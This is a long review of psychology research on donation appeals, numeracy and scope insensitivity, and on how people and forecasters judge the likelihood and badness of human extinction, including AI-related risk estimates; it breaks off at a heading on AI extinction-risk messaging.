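Figures can also describe what a charity achieves, and such figures shouldn't make donors feel that the problem is hopeless. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2017) tested this kind of evidence in a charity's letters to its own donors. Every letter told one person's story, and some added scientific findings about the programme's impact. On average, adding the findings changed neither the likelihood of giving nor the size of gifts.

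The average did not show that donors responded in opposite ways. When the letter included the findings, people who had made large gifts in the past became more likely to give, and gave more, while people who had made small gifts became less likely to give. Karlan and Wood suggest that small donors give for the warm glow, which analysis weakens, while large donors want to do good and welcome evidence that they are succeeding. If so, each side of the disagreement is right about a different group of donors, and a charity could send each group a different letter.

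The evidence for this split is limited. *Previous experimental evidence (ours and others)*, a review of such experiments, notes that the letters with scientific findings also left out some emotional material, so small donors may have been reacting to the loss of that material rather than to the science. The review adds that donors may have been responding to Yale University's name, and that the findings did not state the impact per dollar. Large donors also differ from small ones in more than their motives. They probably have more money and a closer relationship with the charity, and may expect it to report results to them.

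Reinstein and Bergh (2020), in *Empathic and Numerate Giving*, varied the emotional material and the figures separately in six experiments. Some participants saw a photograph of an identified victim. Some saw figures on how much of a charity's money reaches its programmes, or on what those programmes achieve. Reinstein and Bergh thought the photograph might determine whether people gave and the figures might determine how much. The photographs made people more likely to give, and more likely to give away their entire bonus, but the figures had no effect on donations.

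An earlier version of the research covered seven experiments with online workers, British students and regular American donors. Its preliminary conclusion was that figures don't much disrupt giving prompted by emotion, although the experiments might have missed small effects. The same analysis suggested that exaggerated claims of effectiveness raise more money than realistic ones. That would put honest charities at a disadvantage, because many people think saving a life costs far less than it does, and an accurate figure may disappoint them.

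Giving is much more closely related to people's own opinions of a charity's effectiveness than to experimental manipulations of its effectiveness. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) found correlations of 0.42 for opinions and 0.03 for manipulations, which correspond to about 18 per cent and 0.1 per cent of the variation in giving.

Much of that gap could arise because people who already care about a cause assume that helping it works. In two studies with 600 people in total, those who felt more empathy for the recipients also thought a donation would be more effective, even when the researchers encouraged them to deliberate. This is a reason to be careful with impact ratings like those in the clean-water experiment. The manipulations may also have been too weak. A sentence about a charity's success may not change what a reader believes, in which case the 0.03 shows only that beliefs are hard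 to shift.

### Large numbers and small numbers

The most direct test of whether readers use the figures is *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025), which reports three preregistered experiments on cash donations to poor people. In the first, three groups read either a recipient's own story, a philosophical argument for giving based on Peter Singer's, or numerical results from an evaluation of a cash programme. Two other groups imagined being either a reasonable donor or a suffering recipient. All five groups gave more than a control group. Those who read the story gave significantly more than every other group, and those who read the numerical results gave somewhat more than those who read the argument.

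So far, the evidence favors giving figures over giving none. Vieira and colleagues then wrote two versions of the numerical results, one describing a highly effective programme and the other a programme that had barely helped anyone. Donations were about the same for both, so including figures had raised giving without making donors more responsive to how effective the programme was.

Perhaps readers took the mere presence of figures as a sign that the programme was serious and somebody had checked it. They may also not have known what counts as a good result, like the students who rated an exam score without knowing the range. The second explanation is more hopeful, because a charity could address the problem by adding a standard of comparison, such as the typical result of other aid programmes. If donations still didn't respond to the difference, ignorance of the usual range would be a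 poor explanation.

An explanation of how a problem arises may persuade people more than evidence of a statistical link. *Causal reasoning and donation intention* reports an experiment in which people were more willing to donate after reading how a cause leads to an outcome than after reading that the two regularly change together. But an explanation of how drought causes hunger is the same for a small drought and a large one, so it is another way to raise donations without making them depend on scale.

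### When a large number is reassuring

Figures could also reduce concern by changing what readers believe about a danger, whereas psychic numbing changes how much they feel. Eskreis-Winkler, Peres and Fishbach argue in *The Bigger the Problem the Littler* that a problem's large scope can make it seem less dangerous.

Such an inference can be sensible. Someone who hears that 50 million people have caught a virus, and knows several who recovered within days, may reasonably conclude that it is usually mild. The mistake is to treat the danger to each person as the total harm. If the number of cases rises a thousandfold and a reader halves their estimate of how dangerous each case is, they should still think the total harm is 500 times as large. But if they consider only the danger of each case, they will be less worried than before.

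A writer can make this mistake less likely by giving a figure that already includes severity. "Ten million people have this condition" leaves readers to guess how bad the condition is, while "this condition kills 40,000 people a year" does not. The effect is also a reason to use a story to show what the condition does to one person and a statistic to show how many people that happens to. The story has to be typical, though. A charity that combines its most harrowing case with the number of people who have any form of the condition will mislead readers in the opposite direction.

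### Stories about the reader's own life

If figures add so little, a better story might be a more promising remedy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write about what a policy would mean for their own lives. It asks about a person's circumstances, then uses a language model to write an opening, predict how the policy would affect that person and plan a plot. The person continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

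A preregistered experiment on science funding had 1,007 American participants. Some used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Others read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows how much higher people who used the system to write about the issue scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

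| Topic | Comparison group | Felt closeness of the risk | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cyberattack | Read an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cyberattack | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The risk felt closer to people by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for action rose much more in the one about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. Familiarity probably matters too. Among people who knew little about science funding, the system raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, while among those who knew more it had almost no effect. But the experiments measured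 support differently, with two questions about science funding and seven about satellites, so the topic may not explain the whole gap.

The satellite experiment also allows a cleaner comparison with the expert's story, because that story and the participants' stories both described how an attack would disrupt everyday life. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment, so it differed from the participants' stories in subject as well as in being about someone else.

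Neither experiment varied how many people the policy would affect. Someone who imagines waiting 14 months for a specialist would write much the same story whether the cuts delayed care for a thousand patients or ten million. The system can even make an impossible event personal, and Ashkinaze and colleagues illustrate its settings with a scenario in which gravity stops working. Because it can make any risk feel closer, people still need to know the probability and the number of people affected to decide which risks deserve the most attention. Nobody has tested whether adding those figures to a personal story would weaken it.

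### How large an effect to expect

Most methods of raising donations have small effects. In *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2026) brought together 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and more than two million participants. They estimated the average effect at r = 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.12. When half the participants receive an appeal and half don't, that is a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. In Hart and colleagues' study of single mothers, where people offered $12.83 on average, it would be roughly $2.20.

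An experiment needs about 600 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, far more than the study of single mothers had. But a charity that sends a million letters would still care about a loss of 5 per cent.

In one of those reviews, which covered 60 studies, encouraging people to decide by intuition had almost no effect on donations (r = −0.01). If figures reduced giving by making people think analytically, encouraging intuition should have raised it.

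On stories, however, Saeri and colleagues disagree with the later replications. They advise charities to emphasise individual beneficiaries, because people donated more in response to a single victim than to statistics or several victims (r = 0.13). That figure comes from the meta-analysis of 41 studies on compassion fade. Saeri and colleagues last searched for reviews in March 2021, before several of the failed replications appeared, and they warn that many of the reviews they used paid little attention to publication bias.

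A 2026 review from VU Amsterdam, led by René Bekkers, examined which findings about giving hold up when researchers repeat the studies. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that about 60 per cent of replications reached the same conclusion as the original. The advantage of a single named victim over statistics did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before the results are known. Unit asking did hold up, though as a way of raising donations.

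Bekkers and colleagues also checked published papers for statistical errors. Of the papers that software could check, 46 per cent contained at least one error, and in 13 per cent an error changed whether a result was significant. About 70 per cent of these serious errors favored the researchers' hypothesis. Small experiments with results close to the significance threshold, which are common in research on stories and statistics, are especially vulnerable to such errors. The replications are therefore better evidence than the older average, and a charity shouldn't leave out important figures just to protect the supposed power of a single story.

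Some evidence about a charity does reliably influence donors. According to Lake, the replications confirm that people give more when overheads are lower and when their gift is more likely to take a campaign past its target. Chan and Feldman's *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), a registered report with 1,403 Americans, found a strong preference for charities that seem to waste less (d = 0.70). Donors can judge waste without a comparison, as they did in the overhead experiments, but few know whether a cash programme's results are impressive.

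### Choosing figures to go with a story

Statistics are most likely to weaken an appeal when it asks for help for one named child and then adds detailed figures about everyone else in need. A charity can reduce this risk by asking for help for a group, since statistics did not weaken the appeal for nine refugee children. It could also keep the story and give just one total, which had no clear negative effect in the study of single mothers.

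Evidence of a charity's results will probably have no effect on most readers unless they can tell whether the results are good. It may help with people who have given large amounts before, and it raised more money than no message. Adding a typical programme's results for comparison would take only one more sentence. Vieira and colleagues' two sets of results would suit a test of whether this helps, because donors already respond to them in the same way.

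Donations are only one measure of how well a message works, and journalists and government officials have a further reason to include the figures. Readers can't tell from a single story whether it describes a rare misfortune or a common one. Leaving out the figures might preserve some sympathy, but it would also prevent readers from comparing the problem with others.

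## Whether the obstacle is numerical skill or motivation

Readers who ignore the figures in an appeal may lack the skill to use them, or may understand them but lack the motivation to act on them. Clearer numbers and practice with arithmetic should make readers who lack skill respond more to scale, but should improve only the understanding of those who lack motivation, not their response. Experiments on numeracy and donations don't fully support either explanation, because people who are good with numbers often respond to the share of people helped rather than how many are helped.

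### The case for skill

Numeracy is skill in understanding and using numbers and probabilities, and researchers measure it with a short test. One question asks how many of 1,000 people would win a lottery prize if each had a 1 per cent chance (the answer is 10). A harder one asks how many of 10,000 people would catch a virus if the chance of infection were 0.0005 (the answer is 5). Some studies also measure subjective numeracy by asking people how good they think they are with percentages, which is closer to a measure of confidence than of skill.

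Peters's *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* makes the best case that the obstacle is numerical skill. More numerate people pay more attention to numbers, understand them better and use them more in decisions, while less numerate people rely more on emotions, mood and trust in experts. A presentation from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, describes less numerate people as relatively insensitive to differences between numbers.

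Less numerate people are also more easily swayed by wording. *Numeracy and decision making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006), which reports four studies, found them more susceptible to framing, such as rating a student higher when told the student got 80 per cent of an exam right than when told 20 per cent was wrong. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Numeracy*, only less numerate people see more risk in a 1 in 100 chance than in a 1 per cent chance. But someone who treats two descriptions of the same number alike can still respond weakly when the number itself changes.

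*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) provides the best evidence that difficulty with numbers causes insensitivity. In its experiment, people chose repeatedly between taking money for themselves and giving it to someone else. Some saw plain amounts, and others saw sums they had to work out. Those who had to calculate responded less to changes in the amounts, although random assignment made it unlikely that they were worse at arithmetic. They also favored the other person significantly more often. Clearer numbers might therefore make people more sensitive to amounts but less generous.

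### Count or share

Two experiments tested how numeracy affects donations to children at risk of starvation. In the first, 174 people imagined giving to one child from a group of 100. Some read about "one out of 100" children and others about "one percent out of 100". Less numerate people typically offered about €28 with the first wording and €11 with the second (d = 0.59, based on averages on a logarithmic scale). More numerate people offered about €9 with either wording (d = 0.06).

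This difference was significant (p = 0.04) only when the researchers divided people into a lower and a higher group, not when they used the full range of scores. The experiment shows that less numerate people respond more to format, but it can't show whether anyone responds to scale, because both wordings described the same single child.

In the second experiment, 168 people read an appeal about either one or five children out of 100, with or without photographs. As the number rose from one child to five, the typical offer fell when there were photographs (an elasticity of about −0.3) and rose when there were none (about 0.4). Numeracy made no significant difference to how offers changed with the number of children. The test was weak, though, because the more numerate group had only about 56 people, or roughly 14 for each version of the appeal.

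More and less numerate people seemed to decide in different ways. Less numerate people who pictured the children more clearly also felt more for them, and those who felt more offered more. More numerate people's offers were almost uncorrelated with how clearly they pictured the children (−0.03) but strongly correlated with how much good they thought the donation would do (0.59). The more clearly they pictured the children, the less good they tended to think it would do, perhaps because they were picturing how few of the 100 it would reach. Participants gave all these ratings after naming an amount, so some may have been justifying it.

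The clearest evidence on scale comes from three studies in *Same numbers, different meanings* (Kleber, Dickert and colleagues, 2013), which varied the number of people a donation could help, the total number in need, and the share helped. More numerate people offered to donate more when a project would help a larger share. Less numerate people did not respond to the share, but tended to offer more as the number helped or the number in need rose.

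Suppose one project would feed 90 of 100 hungry people and another would feed 900 of 10,000. The second feeds ten times as many people, but only 9 per cent of those in need rather than 90 per cent. Donors will prefer the first project if they judge by the share fed and the second if they judge by the number. If the pattern in Kleber and colleagues' studies holds here, people who are worse with numbers will more often support the project that feeds more people.

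This is hard to reconcile with the skill view, but it fits the idea that a sense of futility discourages donors. To feel that a gift is too small to matter, a donor has to compare it with the whole problem, and numerate people are more likely to make that comparison. Teaching donors to work with proportions could therefore strengthen their preference for solving a large share of a small problem. They would also need to learn that the number of people helped usually matters more than the share.

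### Values and the number of victims

If motivation is the obstacle, changing people's values should change how they respond to a group, even if nobody explains the numbers. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, tested this in three studies of collectivist values, which put the group's interests before the individual's. They found a singularity effect, a greater willingness to help a single identified victim than a group, among Western Israelis but not among Bedouin, a traditionally nomadic Arab people whose culture is more collectivist. In the second study, people with stronger collectivist values were more likely to contribute to a group of victims.

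Bedouin and Western Israelis differ in many ways besides collectivism, so Kogut and colleagues ran an experiment in their third study. They had some participants do a task designed to bring collectivist ideas to mind. These participants then gave similar amounts to single victims and to groups, and their collectivist preferences statistically explained the change. Since the task had nothing to do with numerical skill, this is the most direct evidence that motivation matters.

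Such a task may not change values much. In a meta-analysis of experiments that primed individualism or collectivism, Oyserman and Lee (2008) found moderate effects on how people think and relate to others but only small effects on values. Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi (2017) reported that priming independent and interdependent activity did not affect culturally variable psychological processes. The finding also concerns a singularity effect that several large experiments have failed to find.

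Even if the priming result is right, equal gifts to one victim and to a group mean that giving did not rise with the number of victims, an elasticity of 0. Someone who cares about a village as a community may give the same amount whether it has 50 people or 500, much as Swedish students offered no more to a family of eight than to a family of two.

Research with children also suggests that skill isn't enough. In *The development of scope insensitivity in sharing behavior*, Kogut and Slovic (2016) observed how children between about four and eight years old shared what they had been given. Younger children shared less overall but gave more to a group than to one child. Older children, and those who were better at understanding other people's thoughts, gave more to a single, identified child. Older children are presumably better at counting, so a lack of skill can't explain why they gave less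 to the group, but a growing ability to imagine one person's feelings might.

Adults can also feel more for a larger group and still not give more. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, eight children aroused more compassion than one, but neither the proportion of people willing to donate nor the average amount differed significantly between the two conditions. However, participants were donating from an imaginary $25.

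### Effective altruists and organ donors

Unusually generous people offer another way to compare skill with motivation. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 176 members of the general public with two such groups: 119 effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. On average, the effective altruists said they gave away 15.6 per cent of their income, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the public 3.7 per cent.

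Effective altruists did better than the public on several measures of reasoning, and organ donors scored higher on most measures of empathy. But both groups chose more effective charities more often than the public did when dividing money over 16 trials. Law and colleagues then combined the measures into a reasoning score and an empathy score. The table shows which score predicted each kind of helping when they analyzed both scores together.

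| Outcome | Effective altruists | Organ donors | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to more effective charities | Both | Both | Neither |
| Giving up money for other people | Empathy | Neither | Empathy |
| Believing in helping people regardless of closeness | Both | Empathy | Empathy |
| Believing in putting effectiveness first | Reasoning | Reasoning | Neither |
| Approving of help that does more good for distant strangers | Both | Neither | Reasoning |

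These results count against the idea that empathy always gets in the way of effective or impartial helping, since people with more empathy often did better on both. But among the general public, the group most appeals have to reach, neither empathy nor reasoning scores predicted giving to more effective charities. In an exploratory analysis, members of the public who reasoned better put more weight on effectiveness if they were high in empathy but less if they were low in it, which suggests that each trait may help only in combination with the other.

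Among both effective altruists and the public, people with higher reasoning scores gave a smaller share of their income. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make people think about what else the money could buy, or may guide where they give without affecting how much. If so, reasoning skill would help more with dividing a fixed budget than with raising a larger one.

The study can't settle the disagreement about scale. It had no numeracy test, and its tasks measured whether people favored effective or impartial help, not how steeply their response rose with the number of victims. The sample of organ donors was also too small to detect weak relationships reliably. And the effective altruism movement encourages its members to reason about where to give, which may explain why reasoning and effective giving are so closely related in that group.

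### Would training in numeracy help?

Even if more numerate people respond more to scale, training in numeracy might not help, because numerate people also tend to have more education, and some may have become numerate because they already cared about figures. A difference from years of schooling may also be much larger than a short course can produce. Only a trial that randomly assigns people to training can deal with these problems, and no published trial seems to have measured whether training makes people respond more to the number of victims.

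*The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021) comes closest to testing whether numerical skill is the obstacle. Over six sessions, Americans practised estimating sums or differences of written numbers or groups of dots, while a control group practised remembering sequences of squares. The 321 people who finished then estimated risks such as the chance of a theft in the next year and in the next five years. The numeracy groups got about 3.9 of 7 numeracy questions right, compared with 3.4 in the control group, and judged risks somewhat more consistently (p = 0.02 in one analysis and 0.07 in another).

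Consistency is a much easier standard to meet than proportionality. A person who puts the risk of theft at 10 per cent over one year and 11 per cent over five is consistent, because the longer period has the higher risk. But if the risk were 10 per cent every year, independently of the years before, the five-year estimate would be far too low, since the correct figure would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. Each participant also judged both periods, which makes it easier to be consistent.

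The gain from the training was small as well. In Chesney and colleagues' statistical model, answering all seven questions correctly rather than none is associated with a fall of 0.24 in inconsistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training added only half a correct answer, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.02. More than half of the people assigned to training dropped out or were excluded, so a public campaign would probably struggle to achieve even this result.

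Dogan (2025), in *Does Increasing Numeracy Reduce Probability Weighting?*, registered a shorter trial with 200 people, who either placed the answers to arithmetic problems on a number line or answered trivia questions. The trial measures whether training makes people weigh probabilities closer to their true values when they choose between gambles. The registry entry gives no results. A positive result would matter for communicating small risks, but would be little evidence on whether people give more when more lives are at stake.

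Skill and motivation are also hard to separate in practice, because a task aimed at motivation can improve skill without any extra teaching of arithmetic. Peters, Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues (2017), in *Improving numeracy through values affirmation enhances decision and STEM outcomes*, studied 221 students taking a compulsory statistics course. Some wrote twice about a value that mattered to them, and others wrote about why a value they cared little for might matter to someone else. By the end of the course, the first group had better numeracy scores, knew more about finance and reported healthier behavior than the second. Their confidence with numbers held steady, while the second group's fell.

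A trial on scale would therefore need to measure numerical skill, confidence and concern separately. It would also need to vary the number of people helped independently of the share of the group they make up. If every project served a group of the same size, helping more people would always mean helping a larger share. Donors whose training had only made them better at working out percentages would then appear more sensitive to the number of lives.

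## Judging how likely and how bad human extinction would be

Anyone deciding how much effort to put into preventing human extinction has to judge how likely it is and how bad it would be. People can lose their sense of scale in either judgment. They may treat chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million as equally "small", or see the death of everyone as only slightly worse than the death of most people. The probability is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, while how bad extinction would be depends partly on values.

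### Why donation remedies may not transfer

In experiments on donations, a safe person helps victims somewhere else. With human extinction, everyone who could help is also at risk, so they have a self-interested reason to act that they lack for a distant famine. But self-interest gives them little reason to distinguish extinction from a slightly smaller disaster. A catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people at random is already frightening, because each person has an 80 per cent chance of dying.

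Few people would expect their own efforts to make a difference to the risk of human extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate how much different actors could reduce this risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0.

Side-by-side comparison also works differently for extinction, because no disaster kills more people. Compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, extinction causes relatively few additional deaths.

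Most of the loss from human extinction may lie in people who would never be born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people could live in the future, over a million times the number alive now. A charity can't photograph these people or present them as a family. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be a loss if these people never existed, and on some ethical theories extinction is bad only because of the suffering it would cause.

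### The same event over three months or six

A government is more likely to fall within six months than within three, so a forecaster who gives the same probability for both periods has ignored scale. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested volunteers for this error in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes how the researchers picked the top performers each year and put them in teams of "superforecasters", who stayed accurate across hundreds of questions.

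In one test, some forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance within six. Ordinary forecasters said 40 per cent for three months and 41 per cent for six, an elasticity of 0.04. Superforecasters said 15 and 24 per cent, an elasticity of 0.68.

If the danger to the regime was constant, ordinary forecasters should have said 64 per cent (1 − 0.6²) for six months, and superforecasters 28 per cent. The danger might not have been constant, but an increase from 40 to 41 per cent makes sense only if a regime that survived the first three months had less than a 2 per cent chance of falling in the next three. The Assad question is an extreme example. On other questions, ordinary forecasters did respond to the length of the period, but less than they should have.

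Daniel Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would neglect the length of the forecast period. He thought they would weigh the arguments for and against the regime's fall and turn the result into a probability, and those arguments are much the same for three months as for six. The superforecasters surprised him by taking the period into account. They seem to have compared it with other periods without being prompted. But the researchers had selected them for their accuracy, so their success doesn't show that other people could learn to do the same.

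People can also misunderstand a disagreement if they neglect the period that a forecast covers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. For a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the two groups' estimates were 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous.

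### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

In a 2022 tournament on existential risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5 per cent.

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample the probabilities of ten events, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming a US president (about 1 in 10 million). People then estimated each risk by completing the phrase "1 in X".

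| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, the first answer for extinction implies 400 million expected deaths, and the second implies about 530 deaths. But the median for AI changed little relative to the median for all causes, from 40 per cent of it in the first survey to 50 per cent in the second. People had a fairly stable sense of how the risk from AI compared with the total, but almost no sense of how large either risk was.

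There are good reasons to distrust the percentages. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research in which people overestimated the chance of rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1. Because an estimate can't go below 0, almost all errors are overestimates when the true chance is tiny. Many people also say 1 or 2 per cent to mean "very unlikely". Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in a podcast interview that she was optimistic about AI, then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15 per cent.

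The second set of answers has problems too. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been expressing an attitude, "as unlikely as anything you can name", more than giving an estimate. The follow-up also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which caused the drop. A better experiment would vary them separately and include a list of mostly common events.

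The public's answer in percentages fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters. This is only weak evidence for the percentages, because those groups also answered without seeing the list of rare events, which the institute had not yet tried on them at the time of the interview. Coleman and colleagues also found a median of 5 per cent in two American surveys, and 15 per cent in a Chinese one. These surveys all asked for percentages, so their rough agreement does little to show that they are accurate.

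Nobody can check an estimate of extinction by 2100 against the outcome, but researchers can test each format on risks whose probabilities are known. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example raised the estimate and made it far more accurate, so examples don't always push answers down, though one guess is very little evidence. Karger also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some formats were producing more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, but it had only a few hundred participants at that point.

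Neither format has earned much trust for extinction, and I would not treat either median as a measurement of what the public believes.

 

### What a track record can show

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right, but it is hard to check whether forecasts about extinction are right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit the subject poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

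Later results support the warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people's short-term accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of existential risk. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the estimate of 1 per cent to that of 6 per cent.

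Ordinary scoring rules barely distinguish between small probabilities. A common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 0 if the event doesn't happen. In that case, a forecast of 1 per cent gets a penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of 1 in a million gets a penalty of practically zero. One bad forecast on an everyday question would outweigh that difference, even though the first estimate was 10,000 times as high as the second.

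Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to test whether people see extinction as a special kind of loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted it into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Choosing the second difference means judging extinction uniquely bad.

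Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

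| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long-term prompt | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad. The researchers themselves replicated the study with the American and student samples, and the main pattern held in both, except that sterility made no significant difference in the United States (p = 0.059). Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the three-way comparison, but most people in their surveys (between 66 and 70 per cent) said extinction within about a century would be bad, compared with 78 per cent in an earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues.

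The majority's answer to the plain version does not show insensitivity to the number of deaths. The first difference is 80 per cent of the population and the second is 20 per cent, so someone who judged strictly in proportion to deaths would call the first four times as large. The second difference is larger only if future lives also count. Adding Bostrom's 10^16 lives makes it more than a million times the first, provided that humanity fully recovers from the smaller catastrophe.

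Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The prompt is the best evidence for this, since it roughly doubled the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, though it contained no claim about how good the future would be. The comparison could have been distorted because only people who gave the expected ranking answered the second question, and slightly fewer people gave that ranking after the prompt. But counting every British participant gives a similar result, a rise from 19 to 39 per cent.

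The prompt did more than remind people of what they already believed, though, because it directed their attention to a particular consideration and included the claim that humanity could recover. Someone reading the plain version might reasonably have feared that losing 80 per cent of the population would end civilisation anyway. The utopian version included the stronger claim that humanity does recover, so its larger effect may not come entirely from the promise of a happier future.

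About half of the British participants and most of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad after the prompt. Some may believe, after careful thought, that people who never exist lose nothing. In the earlier survey, Americans gave an average answer of 4.5 out of 7, close to the midpoint, when asked whether a new happy person makes the world better. Among 71 people recruited for their commitment to reducing existential risk, 86 per cent of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. In the public samples, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but that doesn't show reflection would change anyone's mind.

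### When both judgments are wrong

The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, so errors in the two judgments also multiply. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, but officials put it at 1 in a million. They would estimate the expected loss at 8,000 deaths when it is 8 million.

Suppose the officials also judge severity with an elasticity of 0.2, about the value for road injuries and drinking water. They judge a disaster that kills 8,000 people correctly. Extinction would kill a million times as many, but a million to the power of 0.2 is only about 16, so extinction seems to them as bad as 127,000 deaths. Multiplied by 1 in a million, that gives 0.13 expected deaths, about 63 million times too low.

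| | Probability judged too low | Probability judged too high |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Judged probability | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths, no errors | 8 million | 8,000 |
| Only the probability wrong | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Only the severity wrong | 127 | 0.13 |
| Both wrong | 0.13 | 127 |

In the right-hand column, the errors partly cancel. Officials who exaggerate the probability a thousandfold still get an estimate that is too low, and correcting only the probability would lower it further. Giving people a list of rare events could have this effect if it made their probabilities more accurate but left their sense of severity unchanged.

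### From expected loss to priorities

Coleman and colleagues tested whether people's priorities follow this kind of calculation. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, a version of unit asking. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent.

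That is still far from proportional. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Going by expected deaths, anyone who would give the city top priority if its destruction were certain should give extinction top priority at a chance of 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01 per cent. The city question lowered the threshold but did not significantly change how people weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher scores favor preventing extinction, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

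In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and 85 per cent of them got at least two of three practice problems right. The training changed neither their threshold nor their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. The training used examples of unlikely disasters, such as a volcanic eruption, which may have worked like the institute's list of rare events.

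Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason for doubt. In one survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind law and order. The untrained group in the second experiment scored −0.68 on the priority scale, 1.2 points below the group in the first experiment that had not seen the city question. That gap is more than ten times the effect of either intervention. The samples may have differed, but the questions also came in a different order. People in the first experiment rated the priority just after reading about a risk that would kill everyone and before estimating its probability, while those in the second estimated the probability first.

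## Experiments on messages about AI extinction risk

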